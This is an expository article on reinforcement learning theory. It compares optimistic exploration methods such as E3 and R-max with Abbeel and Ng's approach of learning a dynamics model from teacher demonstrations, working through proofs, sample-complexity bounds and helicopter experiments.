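# Teacher demonstrations as a substitute for optimistic exploration in reinforcement learning

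## Why agents explore, and what a demonstration supplies instead

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which agents learn to act from rewards. The agent, a program or a machine controlled by one, observes its situation, chooses an action, receives a reward (a number that measures how good the immediate result was), and moves to a new situation. It does not know in advance what its actions do, so it has to try them to find out. Choosing which actions to try for this purpose is the exploration problem. The best-known theoretical answer is optimistic exploration, in which the agent treats poorly known actions as if they were highly rewarding and therefore tries them. The agent can also get this information from a teacher (papers also write mentor, advisor, expert or demonstrator), a person or program that can already do the task reasonably well and shows the agent how. Under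 some conditions, the teacher's demonstrations can replace optimistic exploration.

### A cart, a toll road and a bridge

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

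A delivery cart leaves a depot every morning with one parcel. It can take a toll road, which always leads to the customer, or a track to a riverbank. From the riverbank it can cross a bridge to the customer, but the bridge's gate is open on only 90% of days, and on other days the parcel is not delivered. A delivery earns 10 and the toll costs 4. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each state. Its value is the total reward it earns on average, and the horizon is the number of steps over which rewards count. With a horizon of two steps, the toll-road policy has a value of 10 − 4 = 6 and the bridge policy a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. With a horizon of one step, the bridge policy would have a value of 0, because the parcel would only get as far as the riverbank. Where a task has no natural end, many papers instead use a discount factor γ below 1 and multiply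 a reward t steps away by γ^t, so that roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps matter.

The cart must estimate the probabilities it needs to compute the best policy. It counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and uses the observed frequencies as its learned model. The exploitation policy is the one that is best according to this model, with no bonus for novelty. Suppose the cart tries each route once and finds the gate shut, which happens one time in ten. The model then puts the chance of an open gate at zero, so the exploitation policy takes the toll road. Taking the toll road produces no data about the gate, so this estimate never changes. The cart therefore takes the toll road every day from then on, and loses 3 a day compared with the best policy.

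Overestimates tend to get corrected. If the model's estimate for the toll road had been too high, the cart would have driven there, paid the toll and corrected the estimate. Estimates that are too low can last, because the agent collects data only where it goes.

An agent that doesn't explore can settle on a worse option even without bad luck. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes an agent that walks through a small network of paths. Each segment has three yes-or-no features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with weights the agent does not know. The agent first walks the middle path, which costs 13, and fits weights to what it has seen. These weights fit the data perfectly, but they lead the agent to estimate that each of the other two paths costs 14. It therefore takes the middle path forever, although the top path actually costs 12.

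Taking a random action now and then works well enough for the cart, but it fails when the reward comes at the end of a long chain of correct choices. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* proves that if all but one action in each state sends the agent back to the start, the number of random explorations it needs can grow exponentially with the number of states. With two actions and twenty states, random choices reach the end about once in a million attempts.

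### Seeking out what the model does not cover

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved that an agent can do much better if it explores on purpose. Their algorithm, E3 (for Explicit Explore or Exploit), divides the states into known and unknown. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there, and the state becomes known once the agent has tried every action often enough for accurate estimates. In a known state, the agent computes two plans, using a model that represents all the unknown states as one extra state. One plan maximises reward, with the extra state worth nothing, and the other maximises the chance of reaching the extra state within T steps. The central lemma guarantees that at least one of the plans is good. For any tolerance α, either some policy in this model comes within α of the best possible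 T-step return, or some policy reaches an unknown state within T steps with a probability above α/G, where G is the largest T-step return possible. This is because if the known states cannot account for the optimal policy's reward, that policy must earn the rest in unknown states, and so must reach them reasonably often. If there are N states and each needs m visits to become known, all of them are known after at most N × m visits to unknown states.

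R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) uses the same plan to explore and to earn reward. The agent starts with a model in which every action in every state pays the maximum reward, Rmax, and leads to an imaginary state where that reward continues. Once the agent has tried an action in a state a set number of times, the observed frequencies replace these assumptions. The agent always follows the policy that is optimal in its current model, so it never decides whether to explore. If that policy keeps to well-tested actions, its predicted value is accurate, and no other policy can be much better because the model already assumes the best possible outcome for under-tested actions. Otherwise, the agent reaches an under-tested action and learns from it. Over T steps, the policy either earns an average reward within α of the optimum or takes an under-tested action with a probability of at least α/Rmax.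 A cart that used R-max and found the gate at a bridge shut would keep going back until it had enough observations to trust its estimate.

Guarantees of this kind are called PAC-MDP, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) count the time steps at which the value of the agent's current policy is more than ε below that of the optimal policy. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this count stays below a polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). A polynomial bound can still be very large. Their bound for R-max, leaving out logarithmic factors, is S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), and with γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁶ alone is 10¹². This is a worst-case bound, and Strehl and colleagues warn that it can be far too pessimistic for practical problems. More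 important here, the definition limits how many poor steps the agent takes, but not when it takes them or how poor they are.

### Knowing what one does not know

E3 and R-max both depend on the agent's ability to distinguish what it has learned accurately from what it has not. Li and colleagues defined this ability separately as KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning.

KWIK is a standard for supervised learning, the learning of a function from examples of its inputs and outputs. The learner knows a class H of candidate functions, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. An adversary chooses the true function h* from H. In each round, the adversary chooses an input x, and the learner must either predict an output ŷ or answer "I don't know", written ⊥. The learner observes the true output, possibly with noise, only after answering ⊥. Every prediction must satisfy |ŷ − h*(x)| ≤ ε. A single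 violation makes the whole run a failure, which may happen with probability at most δ. The number of ⊥ answers in a run must stay within a bound B(ε, δ), ideally a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H.

The analysis lets an adversary choose the inputs because the agent's own actions determine which states it meets next, so the inputs do not come from a fixed distribution. A guarantee that holds for the worst possible sequence of inputs also holds for whatever sequence the agent's behaviour produces.

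For the gate on the bridge, the bound for learning an unknown probability from yes-or-no observations is (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) answers of ⊥, or 185 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. In the network of paths, a KWIK learner would have detected that the data left the cost of one kind of segment on the top path undetermined, and answered ⊥ there instead of guessing a set of weights. The agent could then have provisionally assumed that the segment had zero cost, walked the top path and found that its cost is 12.

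The same method works for MDPs in general. If a KWIK learner can learn the transitions and rewards, the agent replaces each ⊥ in its model with a transition to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison explain in their review of earlier work in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* that the resulting agent is PAC-MDP.

### What optimism costs

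In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2005) object to the whole E3 family because limiting the number of poor steps to a polynomial doesn't prevent one of them from destroying the machine. Running E3 on an autonomous helicopter would mean flying policies that push aggressively into every part of the state space, including those where the helicopter crashes. In a chemical plant, the same exploration might well cause an explosion.

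Both of these cases are imagined, but Abbeel and Ng add a real one from their own helicopter project. Their first crash happened while a human pilot was exploring the limits of the flight envelope. He moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the strain broke the rotor head assembly apart in mid-air. The crash shows that deliberately searching for the edges of the state space can destroy a helicopter even when a human is flying it. It is not evidence about how E3 would fly, because no learning algorithm was in control.

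The theory of optimistic exploration is not really meant for environments with traps, states from which the agent can no longer reach good reward. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that their results are of interest mainly where the agent can get from any state to any other. They give the example of a state in which every action except one leads somewhere of very low value. A learner without prior knowledge cannot tell which action is right, so it has to try the wrong ones and come back, which it cannot do if one of them leads to a trap.

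An agent explores to collect data, and a frequency count is the same whether the agent or a teacher drove the cart. If a teacher takes the cart over the bridge on 30 mornings and finds the gate open on 27 of them, the cart's model has a 0.9 probability of an open gate, and the plain exploitation policy crosses the bridge without any optimism. The saving can be much larger. Walsh and colleagues give the example of a combination lock with n binary settings, which an agent on its own might need 2ⁿ attempts to open and a teacher can open in a single demonstration.

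### Before, after, or on request

A trace is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards from a teacher acting in the environment. In the simplest arrangement, the teacher provides traces beforehand. In Abbeel and Ng's version, a pilot first flies a helicopter, and the agent then learns a model from the recordings and follows only exploitation policies. The teacher has nothing to do once learning begins, but has to demonstrate enough before anyone knows what the agent will find difficult.

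A teacher can also provide traces after the agent fails. In the protocol that Walsh and colleagues build on, the agent first follows its own policy from some starting state until the episode ends. The teacher may then demonstrate from the same starting state, and the agent observes every transition and reward in both attempts. The teacher can therefore demonstrate where the agent has shown it needs help. But the agent has to fail first, so the protocol suits tasks in which a failed episode wastes time and does little other harm.

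If a single failure is unacceptable, the agent needs help before it acts. It can query the teacher about what the teacher would do in the current state, then act on the answer. For this it needs something like the KWIK learner's ⊥ ("I don't know"), because an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask. *Reliable prediction* describes a similar scheme, in which a system would predict a human's answers where it expects to be reliable and collect training data from the human elsewhere. The same text mentions that learners that choose their own questions may pick the ones that look most ambiguous to them, which can strike the human as merely weird.

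### Two neighbouring problems

In all three arrangements, the agent is given the reward or observes it, but does not know how the environment responds to actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is unknown, and the agent tries to infer it from the teacher's behaviour, for instance by looking for a reward function under which that behaviour would be optimal. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, by Syed and Schapire, studies a closely related problem in which the agent has to do well under the unknown reward but need not recover it. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known state features, with unknown weights. An earlier algorithm for this setting, published by Abbeel and Ng in 2004, matches the teacher's average feature totals, so it earns nearly as much as the teacher whatever the weights are, but not much more. Syed and Schapire's algorithm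 can outperform the teacher by using prior knowledge of which features are good and which are bad. Their main analysis still assumes that the transition probabilities are known, which is not the case for an exploring agent.

Pure imitation ignores the reward. The agent treats the teacher's traces as examples of the correct action in each state and learns a mapping from states to actions, without modeling the environment or estimating value. Abbeel and Ng note that this has worked in a variety of applications, but that it may require careful choice of the family of policies and generally lacks strong performance guarantees. An imitator also has no basis for preferring other actions to the teacher's, whereas an agent that observes rewards can learn a better policy than its teacher's.

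Suppose the cart's teacher takes the toll road every day. An imitator does the same. An agent that is given how often the gate opens, but not the toll, has to infer rewards that would explain the teacher's choice, perhaps a toll of 1 or less or a penalty on the riverbank. An agent that observes rewards records a reward of 6 for the toll road and will switch to the bridge as soon as its model rates the bridge higher, but this teacher's traces contain no data about the bridge.

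## Learning a model from demonstrations and acting greedily

An agent that learns a model from demonstrations can only guess what happens where the teacher never went. If a cart's teacher never crosses a bridge, for example, the cart has no data on how often the gate there opens. In a method by Abbeel and Ng, the agent plans as if its current model were correct, guesses included. If the plan does worse than the teacher's, the agent adds the data from that attempt, updates its model and plans again. Abbeel and Ng proved that the agent reaches a policy about as good as the teacher's after a number of failures that is polynomial in the size of the problem.

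### The algorithm

Abbeel and Ng assume that the agent already knows the states, the actions, the reward function, the horizon H and the distribution of starting states, but not the dynamics, which are the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). Rewards lie between 0 and Rmax. In practice, the dynamics are usually the hardest part to specify, because the states and actions are physical properties of the machine and the task determines the reward.

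U(π) is the real value of a policy π over H steps, π_T is the teacher's policy, and α is the shortfall the user will accept. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. The teacher performs the task N_T times. The agent records the traces and averages their total rewards to estimate U(π_T).
2. The agent fits a model of the dynamics to everything recorded so far. With finitely many states, it uses the observed frequencies.
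3. The agent computes a policy whose value in the model is within α/8 of the best possible value there.
4. The agent runs this policy k1 times in the real environment, records what happens and averages the total rewards.
5. If this average is at most α/2 below the teacher's, the agent returns the policy and stops. Otherwise it adds the k1 recordings to its data and goes back to step 2.

Control engineers have long done something similar by hand. When a controller works in the simulator but fails on the machine, they adjust the simulator until it predicts the failure, then design a new controller.

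With α = 2, the cart stops once a policy averages at least 5, against the teacher's 6. Nobody has tried the gate, so the model has no frequencies for it and the programmer has to choose a default, such as always open. The bridge is then worth 10 in the model, and the cart drives to the river. If the gate is actually open on 90% of days, the cart earns about 9, more than the teacher. If it is open on only 40% of days, the cart earns about 4 and fails the test. The recordings of those mornings bring the estimate close to 0.4, so the toll road becomes the better plan, and the cart takes it, passes the test and stops. If the default is instead always shut, the cart takes the toll road from the start, passes the test at once and never learns whether the bridge was better.

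Abbeel and Ng's main result, their Theorem 3, holds for any α and any failure probability δ. Suppose N_T and k1 are both large enough, where "large enough" means a polynomial in 1/α, 1/δ, H, Rmax, the number of states S and the number of actions A. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm stops after a polynomial number of iterations and returns a policy π with

U(π) ≥ U(π_T) − α.

The theorem does not assume that the teacher is good, and it does not guarantee performance above the teacher's level. It bounds how many policies fail, but not how badly each one fails. Abbeel and Ng add that the proof needs an initial model that is accurate for at least one good policy, wherever the data come from. A few good demonstrations among many bad ones would be enough, as would bad demonstrations that happen to pass through the right states.

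### Where the model has to be accurate

The proof relies on the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh's work on E3. The lemma compares the value of one policy in two MDPs, the real one and a model that differs only in its transition probabilities. It measures the difference between two distributions by their variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the gate is open with probability 0.9 and the model's estimate is 0.8, the distance is 0.1.

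Suppose there is a set of state-action pairs in which the model's distribution over next states is within ε of the true one, and suppose that the policy, run in the real environment, stays inside this set for the whole trial with probability at least 1 − η. Then the policy's value in the model differs from its real value by at most

H²εRmax + ηHRmax.

The bound follows from running the policy in both MDPs side by side from the same starting state. While both runs are in the same state and the pair is accurately modelled, we can match their random outcomes so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. The runs therefore separate in this way with probability at most Hε over the whole trial. The real run leaves the accurate set with probability at most η, in which case the runs may also separate. Once they have separated, their total rewards can differ by at most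 HRmax, which gives a bound of (Hε + η)HRmax.

With H = 10, Rmax = 1, ε = 0.001 and η = 0.01, the two values differ by at most 0.2 out of a possible total of about 10, even if the model is completely wrong about every state-action pair the policy almost never visits.

The H²ε bound is too pessimistic for large errors. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the usual proof, which adds ε of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. They instead track the overlap between the state distributions under the true and learned models. After t steps the overlap is still at least (1 − ε)^t, so for H rewards between 0 and 1 the largest possible error in expected total reward is H − (1 − (1 − ε)^H)/ε. With ε = 0.1 and H = 10, this is about 3.5, whereas H²ε is 10, which is uninformative because the total reward can't exceed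 10 anyway. For the tiny errors in Abbeel and Ng's proof, the improvement is only about a factor of two.

The demonstrations make the model accurate where the teacher goes, so the lemma implies that the model's estimate of the value of the teacher's policy is accurate. They do much less to make the estimate accurate for the policy that the agent computes. The survey gives a second version of the lemma, which measures the model's error only on the data that some policy collected. Its bound has an extra term for how far the evaluated policy departs from the one that collected the data.

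Planning makes the model's errors more harmful, because the planner chooses actions with the highest predicted value, and some predictions are high only because the model is wrong. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) analyses the method of collecting data once, fitting a model to them, and using the policy planned with that model. If the data come from a base policy such as the teacher's, the new policy can reach states that the base policy never reaches, and can then perform arbitrarily worse than the base policy. This is the reason to test the new policy and add its failures to the data.

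### Why the failures run out

The finite-state proof first establishes that the model values the teacher's policy correctly, to within α/8, from the end of the demonstrations onwards.

Call a pair common if the teacher visits it in a single trial with probability at least η/(SA). There are only SA pairs, so the chance that a trial includes any uncommon one is at most η, and the simulation lemma tolerates that. The common pairs need enough visits for their frequencies to become accurate. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to be from its true mean, gives a sufficient number:

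n = (S²/4ε²) ln(S²/(δ′ε)).

With probability at least 1 − δ′, the frequencies are within ε of the true distribution after n visits to a pair and stay within ε however many more visits follow. The agent needs them to stay accurate because it keeps adding data. Later visits count as more samples from the same distribution because a failed policy affects how often the agent visits a pair, but not how the next state is drawn. A visit to one pair doesn't change the estimate for any other.

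The agent then plans in the model. It could choose the teacher's policy, so the policy it chooses has at least the same value in the model, minus a planning error of at most α/8. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a short comment on Abbeel and Ng's paper, objects in general to computing an approximate policy on an approximate model. It asks, without answering, whether merging the two steps could make learning faster or better. In this proof, at least, the modeling and planning errors only add up.

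Suppose the policy fails the test, meaning its measured average is more than α/2 below the teacher's. If k1 and N_T are large enough, both averages are within α/16 of the true values, so the policy's real value is more than 3α/8 below the teacher's. But its value in the model is at most α/4 below the teacher's real value, because the model's error about the teacher and the planner's error are each at most α/8. The model therefore overestimates the policy's value by more than α/8.

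If ε = α/(16H²Rmax) and η = α/(16HRmax), each term of the simulation lemma's bound is α/16, so the bound is α/8. The model overestimates the failed policy's value by more than that, so running the policy must have a probability of at least η of taking the agent to a state-action pair whose next-state distribution the model has wrong by more than ε.

Each such visit adds an observation to a pair that needs it. After n visits the pair is accurate for good, so the agent can make at most SA × n visits to inaccurate pairs in total. Each failed iteration produces one with probability at least η. Allowing for bad luck, the number of iterations is at most

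(2/η)(SA × n + ln(4/δ)), with δ′ = δ/(4SA) in the formula for n.

When the algorithm stops, the last policy's measured average is at most α/2 below the teacher's. With an error of up to α/16 in each of the two measurements, the true shortfall is at most 5α/8, which is within the guaranteed α.

In this argument, the demonstrations only keep the model from undervaluing the teacher's policy. Without them, the agent can get stuck, as the cart did when the gate was shut on its only try.

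In some problems, a greedy agent needs no teacher. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) studies tasks in which the only unknown is a process that runs independently of the agent's actions. Every policy then collects unbiased data about that process, so the agent can simply maximise its estimated value. The cart would not need a teacher either if it could see the gate from the depot every morning.

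### Sixteen trillion demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng's Lemma 6 gives an explicit number of demonstrations that is enough in the finite-state case:

N_T ≥ (4096 S³A H⁵Rmax³/α³) × ln(256 H²Rmax S³A/(δα)).

A very small problem might have 10 states, 2 actions, a horizon of 10, Rmax = 1, δ = 0.1 and α = 1, where this α is about a tenth of the largest possible total reward. The first factor is then 4096 × 1000 × 2 × 100,000, or about 8.2 × 10¹¹, and the logarithm is ln(5.12 × 10⁸), or about 20. The teacher therefore has to give about 1.6 × 10¹³ demonstrations, which would take about 520,000 years at one per second.

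The number comes from the steps of the proof. In this example ε is 1/1600, and a pair needs about 1.3 billion visits before the proof can guarantee frequencies that accurate. A common pair may appear in only one trial in 3,200, so multiplying the two gives about 4 × 10¹² trials. Doubling this twice, to allow for bad luck and absorb a smaller term, gives the full number.

The other bounds are also large. The agent must run each policy about 440,000 times to measure its value, and the limit on the number of iterations is about 7.6 × 10¹². That limit counts each iteration as one chance to visit an inaccurate pair, although the agent runs k1 trials per iteration. Counting every trial would lower the limit by a factor of several hundred thousand.

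So the bound is a poor guide to how many demonstrations a task needs. It gives a number that suffices in the worst case, and the proof assumes that estimation errors all add up, that common pairs are as rare as the definition allows, and that the whole reward is lost whenever the model and reality diverge. Lobel and Parr's tighter lemma would reduce the 10¹³ only by a factor of three to five.

Ross and Bagnell get a much smaller figure for a related algorithm, in which half of the data in every iteration can come from the teacher. Their bound is on the order of S²A ln(1/δ)/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) samples, where ε is now the error in value. With an effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) of 10, this is a few million samples for the example, ignoring constant factors. Because the algorithm is different, the result doesn't tighten Lemma 6, but it suggests that most of the 10¹³ comes from looseness in the proof.

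Pure imitation has an even smaller bound. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) analyses an imitator that never acts in the environment while it learns, and *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) gives the resulting guarantee as a shortfall of order SH²/N after N demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. In the example, a shortfall of 1 takes about 1,000 demonstrations. As in Theorem 3, the learned policy is guaranteed to be at most α worse than the teacher's, but the imitator needs no reward function. Judged by the guarantees alone, learning a model looks worse than imitation. Its advantage is that it could outperform the teacher, though the theorem does not guarantee this.

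The bound does establish how the number of required demonstrations grows. Doubling the number of states multiplies it by a little more than 8, and doubling the horizon by a little more than 32. This growth is steep but polynomial, unlike that of blind search on the combination lock. For a lock with n states, n steps and two actions, with α = 1/2 and δ = 0.1, the bound drops below the 2ⁿ attempts of blind search only at about n = 70, where both are around 10²¹. In reality, a greedy agent immediately repeats the teacher's single demonstration unless its model overrates actions nobody has tried.

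### When later data can spoil the model

A helicopter's position, speed and orientation vary continuously, so the agent hardly ever meets the same state twice and cannot count transitions. For such systems Abbeel and Ng assume dynamics of the form

x_{t+1} = Aφ(x_t) + Bu_t + w_t.

Here x_t is the state, a list of n_S numbers, and u_t is the control input, a list of n_A numbers. The known function φ computes features of the state, and these features can be nonlinear. The noise w_t is independent across steps and normally distributed, with known variance σ² in each component. The agent learns the matrices A and B by regularized linear regression, which picks the entries that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors plus a small penalty on large entries. Theorem 3 also holds for these systems, with polynomials in n_S, n_A and the size of the matrices instead of the numbers of states and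 actions.

The finite-state proof does not carry over directly, because in that setting each state-action pair had its own estimate. Here the same two matrices predict every step, so data from a failed policy far from the teacher's route also change the predictions along that route. The later data are also not independent samples, because the agent computed the failed policy from a model fitted to earlier noisy data, so where the helicopter goes next depends on that noise. Standard results about averages of independent observations therefore don't apply, and the new data could conceivably lead the agent to a wrong model and undo what it had learned from the teacher.

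Abbeel and Ng rule this out even for an adversary who chooses each later input after seeing all the previous data. The proof's only restriction on the adversary is that it cannot choose the noise in the outcome.

Each row of the matrices is a separate regression, so consider one of them. Let θ* be the true parameters, θ a wrong candidate, and d the difference between their predictions for some input. The true parameters miss the outcome by the noise w, and the candidate misses it by d + w. The candidate's squared error is therefore larger by

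(d + w)² − w² = d² + 2dw.

The noise averages to zero whichever input the adversary chose, so the candidate's loss exceeds the true model's by d² on average, and d² is never negative. The relative loss Z is the running total of these differences in loss.

We call a candidate inaccurate if, with probability above η, its prediction is off by more than ε at some step of a teacher's trial. For such a candidate, Z grows by at least ηε² per teacher trial on average, so over N_T trials it grows by at least ηε²N_T on average. Azuma's inequality, which is similar to Hoeffding's but does not require independence, shows that the actual growth is very likely close to the average.

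Lucky noise in the later data can make Z fall for a while, so the candidate could catch up. To limit how far Z falls, we restart it at zero after the demonstrations and define Y = exp(−Z/(2σ²)). Each new data point multiplies Y by exp(−(d² + 2dw)/(2σ²)). For normal noise with variance σ², this factor averages 1 whatever d is, so Y is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

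The gambler starts with 1 and cannot go into debt. In a fair game, the probability of ever reaching K is then at most 1/K, whatever the strategy. To make up a margin a, the candidate needs Y to reach exp(a/(2σ²)), so its chance of ever making up the margin is at most exp(−a/(2σ²)). For a margin of 20σ², this bound is about 1 in 22,000. Abbeel and Ng give the exponent as a/σ², which appears to be a slip, but the difference affects only constants.

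Since the margin grows in proportion to N_T, the chance that a particular inaccurate candidate ever has a smaller loss than the true parameters falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations. The proof covers the infinitely many candidates with a fine grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters, but the chance at each point falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations, so a polynomial number of demonstrations is enough for all of them. The regression picks the parameters with the smallest loss, so with high probability it never picks inaccurate ones.

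To apply the simulation lemma, Abbeel and Ng convert errors in the predicted next state into variation distance. If the prediction is off by a distance m, the variation distance is at most m/(√(2π)σ). The model therefore still gives the correct value for the teacher's policy, and as before, the agent must have overrated any policy that fails.

The proof must still show that the failures eventually stop, and here it has no list of pairs to work through. Abbeel and Ng use an earlier result on online regression, which implies that the number of badly predicted steps in N iterations grows at most about as fast as √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. But each failed iteration has at least a fixed chance of producing such a step, so if failures continued, the number would grow in proportion to N. To use made-up constants, if the number of bad steps were at most 100√N and at least N/10, both bounds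 could hold only up to N = 1,000,000, so the algorithm must have stopped by then. The conference paper only roughly sketches this last part, and the sketch ignores the fact that k1 depends on N.

### When no model in the class is right

Both proofs assume that some model in the agent's class describes the real system exactly. This always holds with finitely many states, because a table of frequencies can represent any transition probabilities. But no real helicopter's dynamics are exactly linear in a chosen set of features, so there may be no θ* that predicts best everywhere. The agent then has to trade accuracy in one region against accuracy in another, and the martingale argument no longer guarantees that the model stays accurate along the teacher's route.

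Ross and Bagnell point out that the teacher's recordings become a smaller share of the data as failed trials accumulate, so the regression can end up fitting the later flights well and the recordings poorly. To prevent this, they draw half of the data in every iteration from the current policy and half from a fixed source that covers the states good policies visit. The teacher is an obvious candidate for that source. If some model in the class has a low error on the combined data, the method finds a policy that does nearly as well as any policy the fixed source covers.

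Ross and Bagnell compared their method with Abbeel and Ng's on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state. In one task the helicopter had to hover in strong noise, with or without a control delay that the linear model could not represent. In the other it had to fly a "nose-in funnel", circling a vertical axis with its nose pointing at it. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm improved on its initial policy and then plateaued when hovering, and it improved only slightly on the funnel. Ross and Bagnell's method kept improving, and when hovering it eventually did better than the controller that served as its teacher.

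Ross and Bagnell attribute the plateau to the lack of further demonstrations after the first iteration. Their experiment shows that it helps to keep including data from the teacher when the model is only approximate and demonstrations are few. The teacher supplied only about 100 transitions for hovering and 500 for the funnel in the first iteration, so the experiment doesn't show how the original algorithm would perform with a long initial demonstration.

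Models learned from a pilot worked well on real helicopters long before anyone had such comparisons for them. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) had a pilot fly a radio-controlled helicopter, used the flights to help find a dynamics model and a reward function, and then computed a controller. The helicopter completed a forward flip, a sideways roll and two kinds of funnel, which they describe as the first autonomous completion of these manoeuvres on a real helicopter. A human pilot cannot fly anything like 10¹³ demonstrations, though the flights are not a clean test of Theorem 3, which takes the reward as known. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) describe later work in which a helicopter also flew "chaos", often considered the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, after the pilot had demonstrated only flips on the spot.

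## What "no explicit exploration" does and does not promise

Abbeel and Ng write that, after a teacher's demonstration, "no explicit exploration is necessary". Explicit exploration means choosing an action in order to learn about it, which their agent never does. The agent can still end up in places that neither it nor the teacher has seen, because its model may wrongly predict a high reward there. Whether this happens depends partly on what the model predicts where it has no data.

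### A road and an untried bridge

In a hypothetical example, a cart can reach a customer by a road or a bridge. The teacher always takes the road, which is worth 0.5, and nobody has tried the bridge. The bridge either always holds, and crossing it is worth 1, or always collapses, and the cart crashes and earns 0. The teacher's traces fit both possibilities equally well, so the programmer has to choose a default for the model.

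With a pessimistic default, the greedy agent takes the road and stops. It never crashes, but if the bridge would have held, it earns half of what it could have.

With an optimistic default, the greedy agent crosses the bridge. If the bridge holds, the agent earns twice as much as the teacher. If it collapses, the cart crashes, and the algorithm keeps trying the bridge because it runs every new policy k1 times before evaluating it. For a one-step task with Rmax = 1 and α = 0.2, k1 is more than 3,200. The algorithm has no rule for stopping after a crash, though an engineer would step in after the first one.

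R-max crosses the bridge too.

| Agent | If the bridge holds | If the bridge collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, pessimistic default | Takes the road, earns 0.5 | Takes the road, earns 0.5 |
| Greedy, optimistic default | Crosses, earns 1 | Crosses and crashes |
| R-max | Crosses, earns 1 | Crosses and crashes |

On this problem, the optimistic greedy agent behaves like R-max. They would differ if crossing the bridge gave a reward of only 0.8 and there were ten other untested tracks. A greedy agent that tried the bridge first would stop there, having beaten the teacher. R-max would try the other tracks too, because it assumes that each gives a reward of 1.

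Theorem 3 applies with either default. With α = 0.2, it guarantees a final policy worth at least 0.3, and the road already meets that bound.

### Failures as unplanned exploration

A greedy agent's failures provide the kind of data that E3 gathers through deliberate exploration. Abbeel and Ng's proof has much the same structure as the central lemma behind E3, but it uses the teacher's return in place of the best possible return.

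Such failures are useful data. In a robot experiment in *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a dynamics model trained on the successful and failed attempts of a policy with broader coverage predicted new episodes better than one trained on the attempts of a narrower policy.

Theorem 3 does not limit how dangerous a failure can be. Rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, so a crash counts as no worse than a wasted trial. Every trial also begins from a state drawn from the starting distribution, which assumes that a crashed cart can always be replaced. We could penalize crashes more heavily by giving them a reward of −100, then adding 100 to every reward to keep them all nonnegative. But this would raise Rmax from 1 to 101, and the number of demonstrations the theorem shows to be sufficient grows with the cube of Rmax, so it would rise about a million-fold.

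Even this penalty would not stop an agent whose model predicts that the bridge will hold, because that agent expects no crash. The penalty helps only if the model gives both outcomes some probability. The agent would then cross only if it put the chance of the bridge holding above 99.5% instead of 50%.

Abbeel and Ng respond to the danger by writing that, in practice, exploitation policies "tend to be more benign". They report that none of the many dozens they had used on their helicopter ever deliberately jerked it back and forth, as the human pilot did before their first crash. A plausible reason is that E3 heads for unfamiliar states because they are unfamiliar, whereas a greedy agent goes there only if its model predicts a good reward.

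Still, this is one group's experience with one kind of machine, not part of the theorem. It also concerns a particular kind of manoeuvre rather than how often the helicopter crashed. Abbeel and Ng also argue that a client who pays for each experiment would rather see a best attempt at the task every time than a long series of runs to collect data. That seems right where failures only cost money, but not where even one is unacceptable.

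### The teacher's level and the optimum

Because Theorem 3 compares the agent with its teacher, an agent that takes the road forever counts as a success even if the bridge would have held. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when a greedy learner also finds the best policy. They measure its regret, which here means the total reward it loses compared with that policy. Their learner has a finite list of candidate models, one of which is true, and some initial data, which a teacher could supply. In each round it picks the model that fits the data best and follows that model's best policy.

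The learner can get stuck if the list contains what Slivkins and colleagues call a decoy, a false model that correctly predicts everything that happens under its own best policy, although some other policy is better. If the bridge really holds, the model in which it collapses is a decoy. That model's best policy is to take the road, and its predictions about the road are correct, so taking the road never produces evidence against it.

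If there is no decoy, the greedy learner's expected regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, whatever the initial data. If there is a decoy, some sets of initial trials give the learner a positive probability of following the decoy's policy forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Slivkins and colleagues prove this for bandits, which have a single decision per round. Their Theorem 10 extends it to episodic reinforcement learning, provided that the same outcomes are possible under every model.

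In the theorem, the probability of getting stuck may be tiny, because the learner has already tried every policy several times and gets stuck only if the results are misleading. A learner whose traces all come from the road can get stuck even without misleading results, because the true model and the decoy fit its data equally well and the default determines which one it chooses.

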